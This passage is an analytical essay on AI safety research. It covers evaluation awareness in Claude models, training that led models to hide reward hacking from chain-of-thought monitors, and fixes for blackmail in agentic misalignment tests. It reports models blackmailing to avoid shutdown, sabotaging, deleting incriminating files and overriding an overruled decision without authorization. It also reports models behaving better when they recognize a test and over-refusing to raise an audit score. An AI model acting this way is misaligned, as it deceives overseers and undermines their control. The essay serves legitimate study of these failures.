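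The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar rise, from 3.5% of the institute's scenarios in which Sonnet 4 mentioned being tested to 16.6% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier models at telling them apart. Perhaps Sonnet 4 recognized just as many tests and misbehaved anyway. If so, recognition alone can't explain the improvement, and training must have changed what the model does once it recognizes a test.

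### Comparing the model before and after training

To look for changes inside the model, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version from partway through *post-training*, the stages that follow pretraining. The company checked that the autoencoder also worked on other versions. It then ran an early version and the final model on the same prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. Some of the prompts were *honeypot evaluations*, staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

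Four of the features whose activity rose on the honeypots seemed relevant. They respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. On one set of honeypots, Anthropic measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about tests could not have activated the features. The features' activity on ordinary documents barely changed.

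Two features that became less active suggest a different explanation. One responds to mystical and often harmful AI characters, and the other to prompts that describe a misaligned AI to get around a model's rules. Anthropic takes their decline as a sign that the model's behavior had really improved. The comparison therefore supports both explanations, and it can't show how much either change affected behavior.

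Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, using the scores that each model gives to every possible next word:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If a word scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 raises its score to 4. References to being tested appeared more often and earlier in the amplified model's output. They sometimes appeared in scenarios where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 produced none, which suggests that the ordinary model can detect a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

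### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic then used activation steering to suppress 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four that had risen. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that describes the assistant as being tested and one that describes it as having a conversation. Anthropic subtracted each direction at every position in the text, choosing the strength by hand to get as much effect as possible without garbling the output.

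The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios. The fourth column covers the range across the directions.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with suppression | Sonnet 4, no suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

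On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less, but only some of these suppressions made it misbehave. Anthropic stresses that the misbehavior rate never exceeded Sonnet 4's. However, Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Sonnet 4 by about 11 points, and suppressing the most effective direction undid up to 9 of them, or 82% by the share calculation used for patching. With 100 prompts, 9% and 11% are too close to tell apart. On research sabotage, suppression undid perhaps a tenth of the improvement.

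The 82% comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others had much smaller effects. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic did not suppress the same directions in Sonnet 4, and doing so might have made that model misbehave more often.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 provides a fairer comparison. When Anthropic suppressed the directions in both versions, misbehavior rose more in the earlier one, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. If suppression removes recognition equally well from both, the remaining difference must come from something else that improved during training. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness" and had also improved in ways that don't depend on that awareness. The experiments support both conclusions, but the relative size of the two effects varies too much between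 tests to summarize as a single percentage.

### Whether suppression worked by another route

To check whether steering caused misbehavior just by disturbing the model, Anthropic suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Doing so reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehavior on the honeypots, so disturbance alone probably does not explain the chosen features' effects. The control is less informative for the four directions taken from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same length as the features.

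Even a meaningful direction could represent something other than evaluation awareness alone. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behavior, but thinks this is unlikely because neither the paired prompts nor the text that activates the features mentions ethics. There is more reason to doubt the interpretation of the feature for fake or suspicious content, because it makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely and many honeypots involve fraud. Suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing within the scenario, rather than making it believe the scenario is real.

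Two observations count against this. In one audit with the feature suppressed, the model used private data it had been told not to use, but it also wrote that this violated the policy, so it had detected the violation. Suppression also caused no misbehavior in the financial-crime scenarios, where detecting fraud should matter most. However, a model could recognize that an action is wrong but have that recognition affect its behavior less, and the financial scenarios may offer less incentive to misbehave.

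Suppression could also interfere with the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic says this lack of discussion is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. It suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without weighing the ethics, or may have somewhat damaged its reasoning.

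A developer could test for these other routes by suppressing the same directions during realistic work with chances to cheat but no sign of a test. If the directions represent only evaluation awareness, suppressing them should change little. If misbehavior rises as much as it does in tests, they must also represent something else.

Anthropic checked whether the four features matter when nobody interferes with them. It collected ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity was slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. Differences in these features therefore explain little of why the model behaved well on one attempt and badly on another. The features could still explain more of the change over training, since training may have raised their activity on every attempt.

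### Scenarios that gave no sign of a test

Anthropic argues that the model's awareness of being evaluated does not undermine the overall conclusion that it is very safe. Many of the test scenarios, covering almost every kind of risk Anthropic studied, were less obviously artificial, and in these the model consistently did not mention being tested. Anthropic also saw no significant differences in the model's behavior across tests, late training, and trial use by staff and outsiders.

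This is a good argument against the idea that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well only when it recognizes a test. But the model may recognize a test without saying so, as the amplification experiment suggests. Trial use didn't show an improvement either. Anthropic had a second model review about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions in its coding tool and found no more concerning behavior than with earlier models. Such behavior was already very rare there, so the check could have revealed a serious problem but was unlikely to show that training had improved the model's behavior.

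### Results for later models

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling its honeypots, but did not do so for Claude Opus 4.5. It repeated the suppression experiments on Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehavior, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

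Suppression has affected different behaviors in different models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that with suppression the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception and self-preservation changed little. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterward, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. A developer can't assume that a reassuring result for one model will hold for the next.

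Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity. The company described the effects on behavior as modest so far but worth watching closely.

For the newest system card, on Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), an investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit conversation, and a judge scored how strongly evaluation awareness had shaped the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The share doesn't show whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that the card gives almost no estimate of either. The suppression experiments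 at least compared misbehavior with and without the suspected cause.

Outsiders can't suppress a direction inside a closed model, but they can change what they tell it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a honeypot on which they sometimes cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model could therefore appear to cheat about a fifth as often in an obvious test as in a less obvious one. But peralice calls the work tentative, and the added sentence may also hint that good behavior will be rewarded. A useful control would be a similar sentence saying that a real customer will inspect the work.

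Believing that a situation is artificial does not always improve behavior, either. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents describes how Claude Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. This belief may have made harmful actions seem acceptable.

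"Evaluation awareness" may therefore cover several things with different effects. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model mentioned alignment tests more often as it was trained to be more capable. The researchers first supposed that the model was trying to work out whether a scenario was real, but its reasoning didn't seem to focus on that. In a simple environment built to study this, training made the model increasingly follow hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions. If a model behaves well because it has guessed what the grader will reward, suppressing a direction for "fictional" may not change that guess.

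### Answering a practical question without the whole mechanism

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 experiments as a motivating example in a debate about what research on model internals should aim for. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote several of the patching papers discussed earlier, wrote it with colleagues. They argue that researchers should start from a practical question, try simple methods first and judge the work by whether it helps answer the question. Anthropic needed to know before a release whether good scores came only from evaluation awareness. It got useful evidence by steering, without working out how the model recognizes tests or what determines its behavior.

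The case supports them on this point. Computing a direction from a pair of prompts takes little more than a subtraction, and in Anthropic's longer audits, one such direction was one of the two that caused several kinds of concerning behavior. If suppression had pushed misbehavior far above Sonnet 4's level in the experiments, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to reconsider its claims, even if it understood little about the mechanism.

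Researchers who want a fuller understanding can reply that the same experiments don't show whether the improvement extends beyond tests. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism, and suggests that recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. If only signs of a test provide that reminder, the model won't get it in real situations. But if the feature is a broader suspicion that also responds to real fraud, the protection should carry over. Suppressing the feature during a test would have the same effect in either case.

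The pragmatic approach can partly answer this too. Testing the model on realistic work with the suppression running would help show whether the behavior improved or only the test result, without a complete account of the model. This works best when the developer can build the situation they care about. For rare, high-stakes situations that nobody can stage convincingly, knowledge of the mechanism may be the only basis for predicting what the model will do.

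### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

In October 2026, Google reported a fix that improved one measurement while the behavior probably got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, or reward hacking. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

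Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google analyzed the run to estimate how training affects written reasoning. The table shows what changed during the run and what a developer with only that measurement might have said.

| Measurement | Change | Tempting explanation |
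|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% | "The penalty taught the model to take far fewer shortcuts." |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% | "The penalty had no benefit, but we can still catch shortcuts by reading the reasoning." |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | "The model hides more of its shortcuts, so it must be getting worse." |

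The first explanation would be seriously wrong, because it assumes that a model that mentions shortcuts less often also takes fewer of them. The second would leave out that the model had become less open, so a developer who believed it might keep relying on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

The third claim doesn't follow from its measurement either, though it sounds the safest. Suppose the model takes 1,000 shortcuts at the start and leaves 112 of them unmentioned. If it still took 112 unmentioned shortcuts at the end, and these made up 36.4% of the total, it would take only 308 altogether. The penalty would then have removed more than two thirds of the shortcuts, all of them mentioned ones, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts would be unchanged.

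Only the measurement of the solutions rules this out. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the 1,000 shortcuts would have become 1,260. About 459 of these would have gone unmentioned, four times as many as before, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to about 801. Mentions of shortcuts would therefore have fallen much less than hacking-related terms, which dropped by 61%. The model apparently still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. These figures are rough because the signs Google counted are associated with reward hacking but don't prove it in every case.

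Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. The quoted passage doesn't include the rate of shortcuts in the comparison run, so the 26% rise could be an ordinary result of training that the penalty failed to prevent. Comparing the solutions from both runs would show whether the penalty made shortcuts more common or only less visible.

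Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). It argues that they mislead people about how well current models behave, although it adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading the reasoning. Such training could also distort counts of how often a model mentions being tested, because a model that had learned to leave out penalized remarks might mention tests less often even if it recognized just as many.

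A model may learn to leave information out of its reasoning even when developers penalize only its final answers. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalized models only for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated in a certain way. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning as well.

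## Why Claude stopped blackmailing in tests

Anthropic brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in tests close to zero by training it on scenarios that resembled the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way, and describes the training that replaced it. Kutasov and colleagues think a model behaves better in new situations if it learns the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior. Their experiments give good evidence that the new training data worked, but weaker evidence that it worked by teaching reasons.

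### Three explanations for the blackmail

In the best-known scenario, the model is an agent that handles a company's email. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle stopped the wipe. Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases like this, where a model working as an agent chooses a harmful action to protect itself or its goal.

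Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
- Training for other abilities had affected the model's behavior in a harmful way.
- Safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model did what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI.

Claude 4's developers now think that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that an agent uses. An AI that learns it will be shut down also resembles a character at the start of a science fiction story, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly.

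To test this, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and changed the assistant's name. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, so its good behavior depended partly on playing Claude. But the test can't show where the bad behavior came from. A new name would have had the same effect if training on other abilities had taught the model to pursue goals ruthlessly and safety training had restrained only the character called Claude.

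Better evidence comes from a model that never received most of Anthropic's usual training. Kutasov and colleagues took a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on a fairly small set of general chats. It blackmailed in about 65% of tests, and most of Claude's later training can't have caused this. The chats came from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, so they may have contributed a little, but pretraining is the more likely source.

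Kutasov and colleagues also offer less convincing evidence that neither kind of later training caused the blackmail. They ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, and alignment improved during training even in the baseline version. However, they trained only on tasks that target harmlessness. The result is evidence against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail, but it hardly tests whether training on other abilities encouraged it. To test that, they would have to run reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks alone and see whether blackmail became more common.

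### Training on scenarios like the tests

Kutasov and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehavior across three honeypot tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

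The researchers then generated the training answers with a system prompt that asked the assistant to think about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training, so the model saw the resulting answers without it. These answers discussed ethics more, and training on them cut misbehavior to about 3%.

In every conversation in the most efficient dataset, the user, not the AI, faces an ethical problem and asks for advice. In one example, a person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defenses affect without human approval. Claude discusses the risks in detail but declines to pick a number, and says the decision should involve the people who run the grid.

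| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, filtered for good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answers that discuss values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of answers, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Three million tokens of advice worked about as well on the honeypot tests as 85 million tokens of scenarios. The advice-trained model also scored best overall for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more situations. Training on scenarios like the tests had reduced misbehavior in the tests but not in held-out parts of the audit. A developer who looked only at the test results would have had no reason to prefer either dataset.

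Released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails in tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4 because the released models differ in many other ways.

The models in these experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it. They could still have recognized it as artificial without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did this in tests.

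### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in the answers mattered. All the scenario transcripts showed an assistant behaving well, so good behavior alone can't explain why some sets worked much better than others. The amount of data can't explain the difference either, because they got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

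But the added system prompt changed more than the reasoning. In one sample answer produced with it, the assistant plans to document the situation, object openly to an unfair decision and look for the proper channels instead of taking an unethical shortcut. In a sample produced without it, the assistant also gives a reason for refusing, that sabotage "would compromise my integrity", but spends more of the answer on its goals. The better answers may have taught the model what to do instead of misbehaving, as well as reasons not to misbehave.

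The answers may also have differed in how much training on them changed the model. The filtered answers were close to what the model would have written anyway, so training had little to change. The model is less likely to produce answers written under an extra instruction once that instruction is removed, so training on them changes the model more, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting.

Another result in the appendix of *Teaching Claude Why* fits this account. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on highly aligned answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehavior more than training without the instruction. The formula Wichers and colleagues proposed for inoculation prompting predicts such a result, because in it the effect of training depends on the gap between the behavior the prompt produces and the behavior in the training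 answers.

Suppose the model initially misbehaves 22% of the time, both in the tests and on the training scenarios, and the training answers contain no misbehavior. Training on filtered answers lowered the test rate to 15%, which implies that *k*, the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts, is about 0.32. If a ruthless instruction would make the original model misbehave 60% of the time, the formula gives a test rate of 22 − 0.32 × 60, or about 3%. The 60% is invented and the formula is rough, but the calculation shows that an improvement as large as the one Anthropic observed could occur without any change to the reasons in the answers.

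Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing sets of answers that are equally unlikely under the original model but contain different amounts of ethical reasoning.

### What the final rewriting step added

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write the advice dataset. Claude drafted a user's dilemma, improved it, and answered it after being told to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then compared the whole conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it better.

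Leaving out the step that improved the dilemmas raised misbehavior to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%. Sonnet 4 started at 22%, so training on the dataset without the final rewriting reduced misbehavior by only 3 points, compared with about 21 for the full process.

This is good evidence that the final rewriting mattered, but it also makes it harder to claim that the reasons in the answers caused the improvement. Claude had written the earlier answers as ethical advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too, yet they barely helped. Either their reasons were much worse, or the rewriting improved something else. Kutasov and colleagues describe the rewritten answers as higher in quality, which could refer to the arguments, the advice, the tone, the length or the attention to detail.

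Developers can't distinguish between these possibilities by removing the whole step. They would learn more by starting with the rewritten answers and changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the rewritten answers | What it would mean if misbehavior stayed near 1% |
|---|---|
| Delete the reasons but keep the advice | The advice was enough |
| Replace the reasons with equally long but irrelevant ones | The content of the reasons didn't matter |
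| Rewrite the earlier answers for clarity, without the constitution | Better writing was enough |

The advice alone could easily have an effect. If the advice in most of the answers is to respect oversight and leave important decisions to those responsible, the model may simply learn to act that way. That habit would prevent blackmail whether or not the model could explain why blackmail is wrong.

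After the advice training, the model's answers in the blackmail scenario contain better reasoning. In one transcript, the model lists five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative, and accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders approved it. The original model had called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and chosen it because being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its decision. If the advice-trained model still refused to blackmail when it had to act before writing anything, its good behavior would not depend on the written argument.

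### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a base model expects of an AI before the model learns to be an assistant. They trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned it on the same general chats as before. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when they used a large set of documents and emphasized stories.

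None of the stories was designed to resemble the honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehavior significantly. Later, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut it by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These later stories described the character's thoughts and feelings, and showed it setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm. Kutasov and colleagues think these details help, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

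This is further evidence that expectations from pretraining contribute to blackmail, because changing those expectations changed the behavior. It doesn't prove that the original expectations came from science fiction, since good stories could also counteract a tendency that came from, say, accounts of human office politics. Removing stories about dangerous AIs from the pretraining data and training again would test their contribution directly, but would cost much more.

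Kutasov and colleagues argue that the models did more than memorize the constitution, because models that recalled more of it also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behavior separately. Comparing models trained on the same amount would be a fairer test of whether recall and behavior are connected.

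The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that they did not fully adopt what they had learned. This gap persisted after training on high-quality answers and was still present in Opus 4.5. A model that answers well about Claude may know a lot about the character without consistently behaving as that character.

Another fix widened the range of training situations without adding explanations. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were useless for the request. Performance on the honeypots improved slightly faster than with the simpler tasks. This fits the idea that safety training had not covered anything that looked like agent work. It also means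 that at least some of the progress came from the wider range of situations.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents teach a model the constitution better than chats do, or why reinforcement learning improved recall of it without improving answers to open questions about values. They suspect that chats can teach a model to make up facts about a topic instead of learning them. In their tests, models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on chats, which fits this suspicion but doesn't show why the difference occurs. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded hacking.

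### The same examples with different reasons

A stronger test of the role of reasons keeps the examples fixed and changes only the explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such a test using preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of a Llama base model, each on documents about a different *model spec*, a description of how the model should behave. One spec said the model had these preferences because it liked affordable things, and the other said it was because it liked American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed the preferences, such as favoring cream cheese over Brie.

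The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on the same chats, so the documents must have caused the difference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less clearly, so the effect did not come from the documents alone.

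The results could also be explained if each model learned a value from its documents and the cheese chats merely strengthened it, whether or not the model understood the value as the reason for liking a cheese. To check this, Li and colleagues could take a model that had read the affordability documents and fine-tune it on chats that fit the value equally well but that the documents never mention. If the value spread just as widely, the documents' stated connection between the value and cheese would not be essential.

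The same method, training on the documents and then fine-tuning, also cut the rate of agentic misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers with written reasoning, left the rate at 48% and 14%. With enough of these answers, however, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without the documents, so more answers could eventually make up for the missing explanations on this test.

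Li and colleagues then compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one divided them into more detailed subrules. The two longer specs were equal in length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for each. Both longer specs reduced misalignment, so explaining the values was not the only approach that worked.

The explanations did work better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened.

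| Model | Rules only | With more subrules | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence here that the benefit of giving reasons doesn't come only from their length or detail. But Li and colleagues identified this failure by examining the models' written reasoning, and they had trained the models on written reasoning that matched each spec. The explanations may therefore have affected how the models justified their actions more than which actions they chose. Testing the models on the same scenarios without written reasoning would help answer this.

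### A similar score from 2,400 simple examples

A very different fix came almost as close to Anthropic's production training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and scored each with Petri, an automated auditing tool that stages difficult conversations.

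The best solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. By this measure, it achieved about 90% of the improvement from Anthropic's full training.

The comparison favors the small dataset in several ways. Chen and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of more than 50 attempts, so luck probably raised its score, while the released model had only one attempt. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the early version trained on the 2,400 examples had already received some training on alignment-related data. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a released model has to go through.

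The audit also combines ten kinds of failure into one score. In the set-up that Chen and colleagues describe for large models, the score is the share of those kinds that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the improvements. Two models with very different weaknesses can therefore get the same score. For example, a model would score 65% if it closed 65% of the gap on all ten kinds of failure, or if it closed about 81% of the gap on eight and none on the other two (0.8 × 81% ≈ 65%).

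A model can raise such a score by refusing more requests. In a run on the open model GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring solution reached 48 points but refused too many harmless requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected it. The best solution that passed their checks reached 21.6. They applied a similar check to the early Opus 4.8, so excessive refusal probably doesn't explain the 65%. Without that check, a developer could easily have credited better values for an improvement that came mostly from greater caution.

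### What it means when different fixes agree

Chen and colleagues show that a model trained on a small, plain dataset can do well on a broad audit. The model improved nearly as much without ethical essays. This doesn't mean that reasons are unimportant, or that the same dataset would stop Sonnet 4 from blackmailing Kyle, because the experiments used different starting models and different tests. Neither of their two lists of failures includes blackmail, although one includes power seeking.

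The two fixes may have similar scores because both bring out something the model already has. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them to be the assistant. If so, a model that already knows how a trustworthy assistant behaves may need only a small push toward that character, and many kinds of data could provide it. Reasons would then be one effective way to identify the character, and simple examples could be another.

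A shift toward the same character would explain why such small datasets work, but so would an audit too coarse to detect important differences. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic could train two copies of the same early model on the same number of tokens, one on ethical advice and the other on the simple examples. It could then compare which scenarios each copy fails, run both through the same reinforcement learning and test them again. If both copies had moved toward the same character, they should fail similar scenarios and lose their improvements at a similar rate.

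The two studies also varied different things, which affects what each could identify as important. Kutasov and colleagues mostly changed the data and concluded that its quality and diversity are crucial. In a separate experiment on sycophancy in a small Qwen model, Chen and colleagues restricted what the automated researchers could change. When the automated researchers could construct any data but use only ordinary fine-tuning, their best solution closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also use other training methods, their best solution closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the training method mattered more than the data.

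These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues prohibited training answers written by a stronger model, so their researchers couldn't use anything like Claude's careful rewriting. They also ran each version of the experiment only once. A developer who says that one ingredient "matters most" should name the alternatives that were tested, because an experiment can't measure the effect of an ingredient it holds fixed.

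Their experiments do support the view that training against a narrow test is risky. When automated researchers tried to improve results on one test of *prompt injection*, in which a model follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, they closed 70.9% of the gap. The same solution widened the gap by 11.9% on one related test and closed only 2.0% of it on another. Like Sonnet 4.5's honeypot training, it produced an excellent score that was a poor guide to behavior in similar situations.

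### Situations that the fix did not cover

Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every released model since Opus 4.5. If these models had learned the reasons for respecting human decisions, they should respect those decisions in scenarios that look nothing like blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models in a simulated AI company. The model is a research agent on a project that removes another model's ability to examine its own thoughts. The agent has already objected on ethical grounds, and the project's leader has overruled it.

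Across five Claude models, the agent interfered with the project without permission in 39 of 100 runs. The rate ranged from 2 of 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. The Claude agent always told the team what it had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs.

The Claude models were therefore open about their actions, as the constitution requires, but they often overrode a decision that wasn't theirs to make. Perhaps training a model to take ethics seriously makes it more likely to act on an ethical objection. The experiment can't test this, because it included no Claude model from before the new training. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario partly by looking for versions that made Opus 4.5 misbehave, so 39% is not an estimate of how often Claude overrides people in real work. The result does show that a model with a blackmail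 rate of zero can still often act without authorization in other scenarios.

Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious about how widely such training generalizes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the finding that training on ethical advice worked better than training on honeypots, since a method can generalize better than its predecessor and still fail in many situations.

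Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to check whether a model learned the reasons by reading its transcripts. A future model might refuse to blackmail Kyle without listing any options, and its developers would then have to look for the reasons in its internal activity or infer them from what it does in new situations.
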